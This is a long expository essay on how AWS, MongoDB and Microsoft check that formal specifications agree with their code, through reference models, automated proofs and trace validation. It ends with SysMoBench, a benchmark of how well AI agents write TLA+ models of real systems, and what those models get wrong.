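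The specification is a set of small programs called reference models. The group wrote one for each component it wanted to check. A reference model accepts the same calls as the real component but is much simpler inside. For example, ShardStore's index records where each piece of customer data lies on the disk. The real index keeps recent entries in memory, writes them to disk in batches and later merges the batches. Its reference model is a hash table, a basic lookup structure. The reference models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the implementation.

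A test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, fetching it, reclaiming disk space and restarting. It applies each operation to both the model and the real component, compares the answers, and checks that the two hold the same data. Reclaiming space does nothing in the model, so if it changes what the real index contains, the test fails. The engineers run tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment. They bias the random choice of keys slightly towards those already used, because a test that picked keys entirely at random would almost never fetch one it had stored.

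A long random sequence of operations is hard to debug, so the testing tool shortens it by removing operations and shrinking values as long as the failure persists. In one case it reduced a sequence of 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations, including one crash.

Crashes complicate the comparison, because ShardStore is allowed to lose data that it has not finished writing. Each write returns an object that can report whether the data are safely on disk. The test requires that data reported as safe before the crash can still be read afterwards, unless a later write has replaced them. A program could meet this requirement by never reporting any write as safe, so the test also requires every write to be reported as safe after an orderly shutdown.

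One of the bugs the tests found depended on both a crash and a chance match between bytes. ShardStore puts a two-byte marker and a random identifier in front of each chunk of data and repeats the identifier at the end, so that it can recognise a damaged chunk. In the failing test, the end of a chunk spilled onto a new disk page, and a crash wiped out that page. After the restart, ShardStore wrote the next chunk from the top of the same page, so the new chunk's marker landed where the last bytes of the old identifier had been. The marker happened to match the missing bytes, so the damaged chunk looked intact to the routine that reclaims space, which then skipped the start of the new chunk and lost the new data. A developer found the bug by running the tests on a planned change before submitting it for code review.

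These tests run one operation at a time. To test concurrent operations, the group used tools that control the order in which threads run. Loom explores every possible order for small pieces of critical code. Larger tests have too many possible orders to explore them all, since even a fairly small one involves tens of thousands of steps. For these, the group wrote Shuttle, which tries orders at random.

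The checks stopped 16 problems before they reached production: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving concurrency. Most could have lost or corrupted data. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models, so even a specification this small needs maintenance.

Two experts worked full-time on the models and tests for nine months, and a third for three months, a total of 21 person-months. The code that generates the operations and compares the results is about 8,400 lines long, nearly 19 times as long as the models. Together, the models and testing code are a fifth of the size of the implementation, whereas Bornholt and colleagues cite overheads of three to ten times the implementation for fully verified storage systems.

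Concerned about upkeep, the group switched from Alloy and other modelling languages to Rust after discussing long-term maintenance with the engineers. Engineers can also use a Rust model in place of the real component when they test something else. For example, a test of the layer above the index can use the hash table and ignore the disk. Engineers who add a feature therefore often have to extend the model to test their own work, and if they leave it out of date, the build breaks. The group also waited until a component's interface was stable before modelling it, to avoid rewriting models.

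After the first version, the ShardStore engineers made almost all the updates to the models, although none of them had experience with formal methods. They were the last to edit 18% of the lines in the testing code. That share is a poor measure of who maintains the code now, because the total includes all the original lines that nobody has needed to change. The slides for a later talk, *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, give the share as 20% and report that a third of the engineers had written their own models or checks.

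The random tests missed at least one bug. An engineer had added a cache to one component, and every test made the cache so large that it almost always held the requested data. The tests therefore rarely ran the code that handles data missing from the cache. A later change introduced a bug in that code, which a human reviewer caught. Once the engineers made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug too. The engineers now measure which parts of the code the tests reach. In 2021 the checks did not yet cover crashes during concurrent operations, running out of disk space, or much of the code that parses messages and routes requests.

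### Proofs that rerun after every change

AWS does prove some of its code correct. Its library s2n implements TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, in fewer than 10,000 lines of C. In *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*, Galois, a verification company, describes the proofs it developed with AWS. They cover a random-number generator, the handshake that opens a connection, and HMAC, an algorithm that lets the receiver of a message detect whether anyone has altered it.

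The team used Cryptol, a specification language for cryptography, to write what each function should compute. A tool called SAW then runs the C code with symbols in place of actual inputs, which produces a formula for the result. Automatic solvers check that this formula always gives the same answer as the Cryptol specification. Nobody writes the proof steps by hand, so SAW and the solvers can repeat this check when a programmer rewrites the function, whereas in seL4 a person would have to repair the proof.

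The team reserved handwritten proofs for the parts that seldom change. It used the proof assistant Rocq to connect its specification to an existing proof that an attacker without the key cannot distinguish HMAC's output from random bits. The HMAC standard changed only once between 2002 and 2018, and the revision did not affect what the algorithm computes. This part of the proof can therefore stay the same for years while programmers change the C code.

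| Change to the C code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the inside of a function | Often none |
| Adding a data field that the verified computation doesn't use, for example for logging | None |
| Adding a data field that affects the computation | Someone adds the field to the proof script and the Cryptol specification |
| Changing a function's arguments | Someone edits the proof script, usually slightly |

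The proofs became part of s2n's automated tests in November 2016. By the time the team published its results in 2018, the proofs had run 956 times and had needed manual updates three times. Each update was ready before the review of the code change had finished. However, many of the runs followed changes to other parts of the library, which were unlikely to break the proofs.

Peng (2024), in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, gives a more useful rate of proof repair for a larger sister library, whose verification combines SAW with several other tools. Every change to that library must pass all the proofs, which take about half an hour to run. In 2023, around 16 of 616 proposed changes (2.6%) required repairs to the proofs. Peng calls this a reasonable effort, and the slide on maintenance also lists "LLM?".

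The proofs of HMAC and the random-number generator each took about three months of engineering, and the handshake proof took eight, partly because the team had to extend its tools. These figures include the time the proof engineers spent learning the algorithms and the C code. Public standards already defined correct behaviour for HMAC and TLS, which saved the team much of the work of stating the properties. ShardStore had no such standard, and its engineers were still changing what it was supposed to do.

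Automation also limited what the team could prove. SAW repeats each loop a fixed number of times, so a single proof about HMAC covers a single message length. TLS allows messages of up to 16 kilobytes, and checking every length after every change would have taken too long. The team instead checked 108 combinations of six lengths, three key sizes and six hash functions, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. The proof also assumes that the hash functions are correct. Each run covers every possible message of a given length, far more than testing could, but the proof does not cover messages of every length.

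A proof can also keep passing while it ignores part of the code. RyanGlScott (2021), in *Remove hard-coded assumptions about use_tickets and client_session_resumed in SAW proofs*, reported that the handshake proofs assumed that two features, which let a returning client resume an earlier session, were switched off. The proofs therefore skipped the resumption code, and rerunning them could not reveal the gap. It was noticed while someone was repairing other proofs after a code change, and the problem was still open in April 2022. The original team had guarded against a related danger, a proof tool that accepts wrong code, by planting realistic bugs and checking that the proofs failed.

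### Where AWS pays for full proof

By 2025, AWS was using all these methods. Brooker and Desai reserve full proof for critical security boundaries, where it can be worth a significant investment. One example is Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its developers wrote an implementation in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it had certain security properties. They then tested the faster Rust version, which customers use, against the Dafny version. This resembles ShardStore's method, except that Cedar's developers had also proved properties of the reference model. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook of AWS says the company has extended Lean proofs to the protocols that protect data in its most critical databases.

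AWS also recovers some of the cost through faster software. Engineers are willing to try riskier optimisations when they can check them. AWS modelled how its Aurora database commits transactions and found a way to reduce the exchange from two network round trips to one and a half. Proofs in HOL Light, another proof assistant, allowed AWS to adopt code that raised the throughput of RSA encryption on its own processors by up to 94%. Brooker and Desai add that a single specification can be used to check a design, test the code and monitor the running system, which spreads the effort of writing it over several uses. They do not say how many hours any of this took.

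### Who should write the specification

In *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again*, Andrew Helwer (2025), a TLA+ consultant, argues from experience against hiring an expert for a few months to specify a system, which a company without AWS's staff might prefer to do. Several clients had asked him to do this in contracts of one to three months. They expected to find design errors early without training their own developers, and to keep a precise specification for later use.

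In the meetings, Helwer would ask what the system did in some awkward situation, the developers would realise they had not thought of it, and the list of corrections to the design grew. But the developers could not follow the specification. For example, they asked why it did not model retries, not seeing that Helwer's description of the network already covered them. When Helwer left, the team lost the person who understood the system best. Helwer suspects that none of the clients ever looked at the specification again.

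In this view, the main benefit of writing a specification is that it forces the writer to think the system through, and the clients had paid someone else to do that thinking. Helwer recalls a talk in which Ankush Desai, who develops P at AWS, said the same of Amazon's engineers. Rath, by contrast, specified a system Rath had designed, and still had both the specification and the understanding when the next feature came along.

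Helwer's evidence is a handful of contracts, and the s2n proofs are a partial counterexample, because outsiders from Galois helped to write them and they stayed in use. But those proofs run automatically, so a developer who can't read them still learns when a change breaks one, whereas Helwer's clients had a document they couldn't read and that no automated test used. Helwer's argument therefore applies mainly to design models. Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to help developers create formal models, which would lower the barrier of learning the language. But if an assistant writes the whole model while the developers look on, the developers may end up in much the same position as Helwer's clients.

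Helwer prefers the approach of Hillel Wayne, who runs TLA+ workshops for companies and writes specifications with a member of the client's team. This requires the client to commit some of its developers' time, which makes the contract harder to sell.

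## MongoDB: keeping TLA+ specifications and C++ code in agreement

Helwer's clients abandoned specifications they had never understood, but a specification can also fall behind the code when the programmers understand it well. *Yet more code conformance checking*, an engineer's message to the TLA+ mailing list, describes this happening on the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform. The engineer modelled several smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) and went through the models with the programmers responsible. This exposed several bugs in which other calls could change a contract's data while it waited for a reply. One of them, in a token that stands for Bitcoin, could have been worth millions to an attacker. The team fixed it and verified the corrected model. A couple of weeks later, someone adding a feature accidentally reintroduced a variant of the bug. The engineer had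 finished with the model by then and missed the change, and only a last-minute security review caught the bug.

Drift is the growing mismatch between a specification and code that changes without it. MongoDB, which makes a widely used database, tried two ways of preventing it. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) report in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* that they gave up on one after ten weeks of work and completed the other in four.

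### eXtreme Modelling

Both experiments tested parts of a method called eXtreme Modelling. Gravell, Howard and colleagues (2011), in *Concurrent Development of Model and Implementation*, adapted it from a style of programming in which developers build in short rounds and write tests just before the code. In eXtreme Modelling, a formal model replaces or supplements those tests. Engineers write several small models, each covering one aspect of the system. They write each model just before the corresponding code and then change the two together. To check that model and code agree, they generate tests from the model or validate traces of the code's execution against it.

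Keeping the models small avoids a common failure. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, a retrospective on the company's website (MongoDB, 2025), Davis describes engineers who try to specify a whole system at once. Their specification is nearly as hard to understand as the code and has too many states to check, so they conclude that TLA+ is impractical.

The evidence for eXtreme Modelling was limited. Four people at the University of Southampton had built two small web applications, a travel agency and a mortgage broker. Because the models and the code had the same structure, the team could easily see where to add logging, and checking the traces revealed three real bugs in the code. But names in the travel agency's model and code diverged within a week or two. The team had also generated its formal models from diagrams, and the diagrams gradually went out of date because the tool could not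 carry later changes back to them. Gravell and colleagues presented the method as speculation about how people might work once better tools existed.

MongoDB's engineers could not follow the whole method, because both systems they chose already existed. They hoped to build tools and experience for future projects, where the specification would come first.

### Recording what the server does

The MongoDB Server usually runs as a group of three machines. One of them, the leader, accepts writes and adds them to a log, which the others copy. A write is committed once a majority of the machines have it. Davis and Schvimer chose an existing specification, RaftMongo.tla, which describes how each machine learns which writes are committed. The specification has four variables for each machine: its role (leader or follower), the number of the current election term, the newest committed write it knows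 of, and its log.

They planned to record traces from all of the server's replication tests, which comprised 423 handwritten tests and 23 randomised suites, and to check the traces against every specification MongoDB had. They added code that logged the four variables whenever a machine took one of the specification's steps. A Python script merged the logs and reconstructed the state of the whole group after each event, and TLC checked whether the specification allowed that sequence of states.

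Each state in RaftMongo.tla covers all the machines at one instant, but no machine can observe the others at that instant. Davis and Schvimer therefore ran all three servers on one computer so they shared a clock. Before logging an event, a server waited for the clock to reach the next millisecond, which helped put the events in order.

Capturing a consistent state inside a single server was harder. The server had to log each change after it happened but before any other server could see it. Otherwise, as in the spinlock example, the trace could show events in the wrong order, such as a follower copying a write before the leader made it.

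The logging code therefore had to hold locks that kept the change hidden. But the server's threads must take locks in a fixed order, or two of them may each wait forever for a lock the other holds. Suppose reading the log requires locks A, B and C, in that order. A thread that has just made its server the leader already holds A and C when it reaches the logging code. Taking B now would break the order, but releasing C first could let another thread announce the new leader before the event is in the trace.

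The database's storage engine keeps older versions of data that a thread can read without these locks. Where the logging code could not get the locks, it could read a slightly old copy of the log instead, because the specification happened to permit one there. Solving these problems took about a month, and Davis later worried that the changes had made the server too different from the real one for a realistic test.

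### A specification that left out too much

When Davis and Schvimer checked the first traces against RaftMongo.tla, they immediately found disagreements. The specification was written to document and check a design, and it simplified everything else. For each disagreement, they could fix the server, avoid the behaviour in tests, change the specification, or edit the trace to match it.

| What the server does | What the specification assumed | What the engineers did |
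|---|---|---|
| Two machines may briefly both be leader | There is at most one leader | Avoided tests in which this happened |
| Machines learn of a new election term at different times | All machines share one term number | Changed the specification |
| A new machine copies only recent log entries | It copies the whole log | Had the script fill in the missing entries |
| Copies on machines that are still joining count towards the majority | They do not count | Let every machine finish joining before the test began |

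The last row describes a real flaw in the server, because a machine that is still joining may lose its copy. MongoDB already knew about it and had deliberately specified the correct behaviour, intending to fix the code later. The check found the flaw four steps into a trace of about 2,700 events, so it could not examine the rest until the engineers changed the test.

The workarounds had drawbacks. An edited trace might hide the kind of bug that the check was supposed to find. To add the extra detail, Davis and Schvimer added or changed 252 of the specification's 345 lines, which increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the model-checking time from two seconds to 14 minutes.

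They checked traces from five handwritten tests and one randomised test before they stopped. The 2020 paper reports that one of the handwritten tests passed, but the retrospective on MongoDB's website says that the traces never matched. They spent four weeks on logging, three on the specification and three on the script. They expected the next specification to take nearly as long, because it would have different variables and need its own logging and script.

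### Generating tests for Realm Sync

Realm Sync kept the data on mobile devices consistent with a central server, even when users had changed their copies offline. Suppose two users start with the list 1, 2, 3. One changes the third element to 4, and the other deletes the second element. When the first user's change reaches the other device, the list there has only two elements, so the software must apply the change to the second position instead of the third. Both devices then hold 1, 4. The software needed a rule for every pair of operations, so its 19 operations required 190 rules. The most complex were the 21 rules for the six operations on arrays, which took about 1,000 lines of C++.

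MongoDB was rewriting the server in Go, while the devices kept the C++ code, and both versions had to resolve every conflict the same way. Hirschhorn copied the array rules from C++ into TLA+ and adapted the syntax, which took about 40 hours over two weeks. TLC caught several copying mistakes. It also crashed when one user swapped two elements and another moved one, because of a bug in the original code that would have applied the rules for that case endlessly. Extensive randomised testing had missed the bug. The team deprecated the swap operation and left it out of the rest of the experiment.

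Hirschhorn then spent another two weeks writing a program that turned the paths through TLC's state graph into C++ tests. Each test gives three users the same three-element array, lets each user perform one operation, merges the changes and compares the result with the specification. Without swaps, a user can overwrite any of the three elements, insert one at any of four positions, move one in six ways, delete any of the three, or clear the array. Each user therefore has 17 choices, so the program produced 17³ = 4,913 tests, and adding a fourth user would raise the number to 83,521.

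| Tests | Branches of the array rules reached, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 |
| About 8 million runs with random inputs | 79 |
| 4,913 generated tests | 86 |

The C++ code passed all the generated tests. These tests established more than TLC had, because they compared the code's results with the specification's. TLC had checked only that all users end up with the same data, which would also be true if the rules always emptied the array.

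Hirschhorn had several advantages over Davis and Schvimer. The merge rules were self-contained code whose output depended only on its input, and Hirschhorn had copied the specification from that code, so the two had the same structure. The server's behaviour also depends on the timing of elections and messages, so making it follow a generated test would have required a lot of extra code. MongoDB had discontinued the mobile product by 2025. Neither the paper nor the retrospective reports how much work it took to keep the Realm Sync specification up to date.

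### Later work on WiredTiger

MongoDB next generated tests for WiredTiger, the storage engine that keeps data on each machine. In *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB*, Schultz and Demirbas (2025) specified how the database carries out a transaction across several groups of machines. They put the WiredTiger behaviour that the protocol depends on in a separate specification of about 332 lines, which let them test the storage engine without the rest of the database.

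Their largest model, with two keys, two transactions and three possible timestamps, produced 87,143 tests. Generating and running them took about 44 minutes, and WiredTiger passed them all. The tests did not cover clients making calls at the same time.

Disagreements between the specification and the C++ code led to corrections in the specification during its development. The first version gave each transaction a fixed copy of the data when it started. But a transaction reading the data as of time 3 may start before another transaction commits with timestamp 2. The first transaction must then see the second's write, even though that write did not exist when the first began. This happens only when a transaction involves several groups of machines, so the rule is easy to miss when studying a single group.

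MongoDB also returned to trace validation, sponsoring research by Finn Hackett, a doctoral student whom Davis mentored. Hackett and Beschastnikh (2025) checked programs that a compiler called PGo had generated from models. They found nine bugs in PGo's software, including one in the compiler, which shows that even generated code can fail to match its specification.

*OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026), which Davis co-wrote, then checked traces from WiredTiger itself. A test program logs each call to the storage engine with its arguments, result, start time and end time. OmniLink treats each call as taking effect at some point between those times and searches for an order of calls that fits both the times and the specification. This avoids the locking problem of 2020 because nobody has to capture WiredTiger's internal state.

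The group reused an existing specification of the storage layer and changed only two of its lines, but had to write 265 more to connect it to the traces. It spent a day on the connection, a week and a half on the program that generates random calls, and four days on a performance problem. The specification kept a record of every transaction, which does no harm in the short runs TLC normally explores but made traces of more than 1,000 steps very slow to check.

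OmniLink revealed two mistakes that made the specification too strict. WiredTiger lets two transactions change the same key with the same timestamp, and it lets transactions that change different keys commit out of timestamp order, but the specification allowed neither. Generated tests can easily miss this kind of mistake because they exercise only behaviour that the specification allows. Trace validation starts from the code's behaviour, so it can expose behaviour that the specification wrongly forbids. Hackett and colleagues have so far evaluated OmniLink only on single machines, because it needs precise clocks.

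### How Microsoft made trace validation work

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) presented much the same problem as the MongoDB Server. It was an existing C++ system that used a modified version of the Raft protocol, and its developers merged an average of 16 changes a week. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) still got trace validation to work, as they describe in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*.

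Traces were easier to record for CCF than for MongoDB because CCF's tests could already run the consensus code (the part that makes the machines agree on a shared log) separately from the rest of the system, one step at a time and with a single clock. Adding the logging took about a day. Davis and colleagues had suggested testing parts of the MongoDB server separately in a similar way after their own attempt. CCF's consensus code is also much smaller, at 2,174 lines compared with tens of thousands in MongoDB's replication code, so its 1,134-line specification could follow the code much more closely.

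The team then spent about two engineer-months, over a period of four months, before most traces passed. They used part of this time to improve TLC and part to find the cause of each disagreement. They made 107 changes to the protocol specification and 88 to the specification that connects it to the traces.

The CCF team combined two of the specification's actions for the check where the code did both in one step. The traces did not record lost messages, so the check allowed for messages being lost between any two events. Howard and colleagues attribute MongoDB's difficulties to not using these techniques. Davis writes that MongoDB knew in 2020 that TLC could infer missing values but feared that this would make the check too permissive. The tools were also less mature then. The CCF team also added a search method to TLC that stops as soon as it finds one path matching the trace, which reduced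 one check from about an hour to less than a second.

The work on CCF uncovered six serious bugs before they affected customers. The team found one after correcting a mismatch between the specification and the code. For each follower, the leader stores a number recording how much of the follower's log is known to match its own. When a follower rejected new log entries, this number stayed the same in the specification, but the code could lower it. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code. A random search of the corrected specification then found a sequence of 34 states that violated a central safety property, and a test confirmed that the real code could wrongly treat writes as committed.

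A second specification, which describes what CCF's clients can observe, took about one engineer-week to connect to the code. It was simpler, and the team already had the tools and experience. CCF's own experts did almost all of this work.

| Trace validation project | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB Server | 10 weeks | Abandoned, with one of five handwritten tests passing |
| CCF consensus protocol | About 2 engineer-months | Most traces passed, and the check became part of the automated tests |
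| CCF client guarantees | About 1 engineer-week | Connected to the code, without any added logging |
| WiredTiger with OmniLink | About 12 or 13 person-days | Two mistakes found in the specification |

The CCF figures leave out the later work of adding detail to the consensus specification, so it took longer in total. But MongoDB's ten weeks and CCF's two months are close enough to suggest that lack of time was not the only reason MongoDB's engineers failed. CCF's second specification also shows that, contrary to what MongoDB expected, a later specification can take much less work than the first, at least when it is simpler and its authors have the implementation in mind.

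### Is synchronisation worth the cost?

In *What if the spec doesn't match the code?*, Hillel Wayne argues that most companies cannot afford to keep specifications and code fully synchronised. Wayne considers either generating the code from the specification or proving that separately written code matches it, as the seL4 team did. Both require a specification much closer to the code, which loses the brevity that makes specifications useful. A specification may also describe things that nobody can implement and the program can only react to, such as a network delivering a message twice.

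Wayne thinks a specification that isn't kept in sync with the code is still worth writing, because it makes bugs easier to diagnose. If a system with a verified design fails, either the programmers implemented the design incorrectly or one of its assumptions was wrong. Without a specification, the design may also be at fault. Wayne considers design flaws the most expensive bugs to fix, and cites a team's estimate that one led to a year of rework. Programmers may also mistake a design flaw for a coding error and apply a fix that only hides it temporarily.

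MongoDB's experience partly supports this. Its specifications had helped engineers design a new protocol and reproduce and fix bugs before anyone tried to connect the specifications to the code. The attempt to connect one of them took ten weeks and brought little benefit. AWS's design models were also useful without such a connection.

However, Wayne's diagnosis holds only if the programmers built the design that somebody verified. At CCF, the people who worked on the specification and those who worked on the code had different ideas of how the protocol worked. They had fixed safety violations that existed only in the specification, and checking the specification could not find some of the bugs in the code. On the Internet Computer, the verified model did not help when the old bug returned, because nobody was comparing the model with the code.

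Some ways of comparing the two also take less work than generating code or proving a match. Wayne recommends generating tests from the specification and cites Realm Sync, but warns that this is much harder for distributed systems. Trace validation can work for those, as it did for CCF, and Specula now uses AI agents to automate much of it. After the bug came back, the Internet Computer engineer added a simplified version of trace validation to the automated tests of some other contracts. It checks each recorded step separately and accepts whatever state the test starts from, so it can miss errors that a check of the whole run would find. The engineer calls it "best-effort". It would have been of little use with models as far from the code as RaftMongo.tla, but the engineer had written these models from the code, and they matched it closely.

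AI has already made it easier for MongoDB's engineers to write specifications that are not kept in agreement with code. *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026), a blog post by Murat Demirbas, compares two courses for the company's engineers. After the first, which offered a day and a half of instruction, only one or two people began to write models. In the second, in May 2026, the instructors taught for less than two hours and let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handle the syntax. Almost everyone started a model, usually of a project they were working on, and some found ambiguities in their designs. The instructors recommended starting with 50 to 200 lines and deriving tests from the specification once the code exists. The post does not report whether anyone later compared a model with the code.

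## SysMoBench: a test of whether AI can write a model of a real system

At MongoDB's second workshop, Claude Code helped engineers describe designs they already had in mind. Writing a model of an existing system is harder, because the author has to work out what the system does from its code. Cheng and colleagues estimate that this takes experts months to years per system. In 2025, when the TLA+ Foundation held a competition for AI tools that work with TLA+, it was still unclear whether AI could do it.

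Judging the result is also difficult. Few implementations come with a reference model, and two correct models of the same program may use different variables and divide the work into different actions. TLC may run a model without errors even if the model describes a different system. Cheng and colleagues found language models unreliable as graders, so SysMoBench instead applies the TLA+ tools to each TLA+ model and compares it with recordings of the real system.

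### Eleven systems and three agents

Four of the eleven systems come from the Asterinas kernel: the spinlock, two other locks and a ring buffer (a fixed-size queue). Four are parts of distributed systems: the Raft implementations in etcd (a store for shared configuration data) and Redis (a database), the replication protocol CURP in a store called Xline, and ZooKeeper's leader election. PGo, the compiler that turns models into programs, generated the last three. Their code is repetitive and full of machine-made variable names that give a reader few clues.

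Each task lists the actions that the TLA+ model must include and those it must omit. For the spinlock, this list specified the main steps and the omissions, such as the guard object. So although an AI wrote the spinlock model, the benchmark's designers chose its level of abstraction.

Cheng and colleagues tested three agents. The basic modelling agent gives a language model the source code and the task description, and asks it for a TLA+ model and a configuration file for TLC. The code translation agent, an early version of Specula, has a language model translate the code statement by statement and then uses the program's control flow to assemble the pieces. The trace learning agent works only from logs of the running system.

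The team ran each agent with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each combination had five attempts at each system, and the best one counted. The agent worked without human help and could revise its model of the system up to three times if the tools reported errors.

### Four measures

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Half for the share of actions that parse on their own, and half if the whole model parses |
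| Running | Actions that TLC reaches without an error, divided by all actions in the model |
| Conformance | Actions in the code's logs that the model reproduces without an error, divided by all actions that the logging covers |
| Invariants | Properties that hold in the model, divided by all properties in the task |

For syntax, a model that fails to parse as a whole scores ½ · n_c/n_t, where n_c is the number of actions that parse on their own and n_t is the total number of actions. For example, if 45 of 47 actions parse, the model scores 47.87%, which was GPT-5's score on etcd with the basic modelling agent. The benchmark tries to run a model only if it parses completely, and applies the last two measures only if it runs without errors. A model that runs without errors can still have a low running score, because TLC may never reach some of its actions.

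SysMoBench measures conformance by trace validation. The benchmark's designers add logging to the real system, and a language model matches the names in the TLA+ model to those in the log. For the last measure, called "invariants", experts write each property as a template, and a language model adapts it to the variables in the TLA+ model. Despite the measure's name, some of these are liveness properties. The basic modelling agent doesn't see the properties and is told not to write its own.

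This scoring could go wrong if the language model matched the names badly. To check for this, the team made ten variants of correct models of etcd and the spinlock, with different names and slightly different levels of detail. All ten got full marks, so the scoring seems to tolerate such differences, at least for these two systems.

### The 2025 results

The table shows the best conformance score among the four language models. "None" means that no TLA+ model reached the conformance check.

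| System | Lines of source code | Basic modelling agent | Code translation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterinas spinlock | 213 | 100% | 100% |
| Asterinas mutex | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Asterinas read-write lock | 395 | 100% | 100% |
| Asterinas ring buffer | 615 | 100% | 100% |
| etcd Raft | 2,159 | 7.69% | 15.38% |
| Redis Raft | 2,394 | None | 9.09% |
| Xline CURP | 4,064 | None | 66.67% |
| ZooKeeper leader election | 5,360 | None | None |
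| PGo queue | 175 | 33.33% | 0% |
| PGo lock server | 281 | None | 0% |
| PGo Raft store | 3,163 | None | 0% |

On the spinlock, every language model produced a TLA+ model that parsed and ran, and Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks on all four measures. On etcd, Claude's conformance scores were equivalent to matching the system on one action in 13 with the basic agent and two in 13 with the translation agent. The other three language models never reached the conformance stage on etcd. Code length alone doesn't explain the difference, since the agents did badly on a generated queue of 175 lines and did better on Xline than on the shorter Redis code. The trace learning agent never produced a TLA+ model that passed the running stage.

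Some of the early failures were trivial syntax errors. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote mathematical symbols such as ∀ where the benchmark's parser expects plain-text operators, and GPT-5 and Gemini mixed in syntax from languages such as Python. Limited exposure to the language probably matters too. When the team asked for spinlock models in Alloy and in PAT, another modelling language, only one parsed and none ran.

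High scores on the properties can be misleading. For the PGo queue, all four language models wrote translations that satisfied every property but matched none of the logged actions. The etcd model that Cheng and colleagues print, written by Claude Sonnet 4 with the translation agent, shows how this can happen. In the action where a server handles a vote request, one line requires the new set of messages to equal the old set plus the server's reply, and another requires it to equal the old set minus the request. Both cannot be true at once, so TLC can never take this step. No server ever answers a vote request, so none becomes leader, and a rule such as "at most one leader per term" holds only because there are no leaders.

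Liveness properties expose such a model because they require something to happen. With the basic agent, the TLA+ models violated 41.9% of liveness properties but only 8.3% of safety properties. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models have limited ability to reason about time. Their analysis of the spinlock failures supports this, since 68 of 70 violations came from missing or badly chosen fairness assumptions. A common mistake was to assume only that the system as a whole keeps moving, which can leave one thread waiting forever. The etcd violations, however, came from missing or faulty logic and from conflicting updates like the one above, so those models would have failed even with the right fairness assumptions.

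Imperfect models were still of some use. The team gave the agents older versions of five systems without hinting at their bugs, and model checking of the resulting TLA+ models reproduced a known bug in each. In the Asterinas mutex, for example, a failed attempt to take the lock released it. In Redis, a paused process could cause a client to read out-of-date data.

### The 2026 rerun

By spring 2026 language models had improved, and the benchmark's team tested eleven of them. It published the results in May on the website of SIGOPS, a professional association for operating-systems researchers. Most of the language models now scored close to 100% on syntax, and scores for running ranged from 30% to 92%. The average was about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16% to 81%, with Gemini 3.1 scoring highest.

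Scores were again high for the simple locks and low for the distributed systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on both Redis and Xline. Cheng and colleagues give syntax and running 15% each of the overall score, and conformance and invariants 35% each, so a formal model that parsed and ran perfectly but failed everything else would get 30%.

The conformance scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the team changed the method. Ordinary trace validation follows a whole log from the start, so one early mismatch can hide everything after it, as happened at MongoDB. The new method cuts the log into windows, each made up of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. For the spinlock, one window might start with thread 1 trying and the lock free, and end with thread 1 locked and the lock held. TLC checks whether the model's action can lead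 from the first state to the second, and the benchmark reports a pass rate for each action. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), which applies the benchmark to specifications in JavaScript, presents this stage as the one that separates modelling a particular system from merely writing TLA+.

The windows cover only what happened in the recorded runs. In one test of the read-write lock, an action had no windows because the program never called the corresponding function. The recorded states also omit details. For example, the team may represent a server's whole log by its length and the term of its last entry, which isn't enough to check an action that reads an entry in the middle. The team relaxes such checks by hand and has no general rule for doing so.

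The leaderboard is harder to interpret because a comment at the top of an April 2026 data file for the SysMoBench website calls all the file's numbers placeholders. The published averages are therefore the safer guide. Among language models working without a specialised agent, the file puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 86.6% overall, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.8% and GPT-5.4 at 79.8%. The eleven language models in the file average about 70% on conformance and 62% on invariants, far above the published averages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Redis, the file gives 75% and the SIGOPS article gives 25%. Both sources give Specula, the same team's specialised agent, full marks on conformance and invariants.

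### Reciting the protocol

The SIGOPS article calls the main failure "textbook modeling". The team asked Claude for a specification of etcd's Raft code. The result parsed, ran and looked polished, but it was close to the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little specific to etcd.

A TLA+ model of ZooKeeper's leader election, written by Claude Sonnet, shows two kinds of error. In an election, servers send each other their votes for a leader and can later change them. ZooKeeper's code stores these votes in a table with one entry per sender, so a server's new vote replaces its old one. The model instead adds each new vote to a set and never removes the old one.

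Suppose there are three servers, so that two votes make a majority. Server 2 first votes for itself and then switches to server 3.

| | What server 1 has stored about server 2 |
|---|---|
| ZooKeeper's code | A vote for server 3 |
| The TLA+ model | A vote for server 2 and a vote for server 3 |

If server 1 also supports server 2, the TLA+ model could count two votes for server 2, although server 2 has withdrawn its own. The model can therefore reach states that the real system never enters. Checking it might turn up a bug that doesn't exist in ZooKeeper, and an engineer would have to work out why.

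The second error has the opposite effect and excludes states that the real system enters in every election. Each server keeps a counter for the current election round, and each message carries the sender's round. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the code first raises the server's counter to 2 and then processes the message. The TLA+ model merges these steps into a single condition, which lets a server process a message only if the message's round is no higher than its own. The server in round 1 therefore can't process the message, and TLC would miss any bug in the excluded states.

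The language model may have made both errors by reproducing familiar patterns instead of following the code. Specifications of protocols often collect all messages in a growing set, because this is simple and the argument for the protocol's correctness doesn't depend on how a program stores them. The evidence is stronger for the first error, since the second could also be an ordinary misreading of the code. The article doesn't describe a more direct test, which would be to change how the code behaves, keep the protocol's name, and see whether the TLA+ model changes too.

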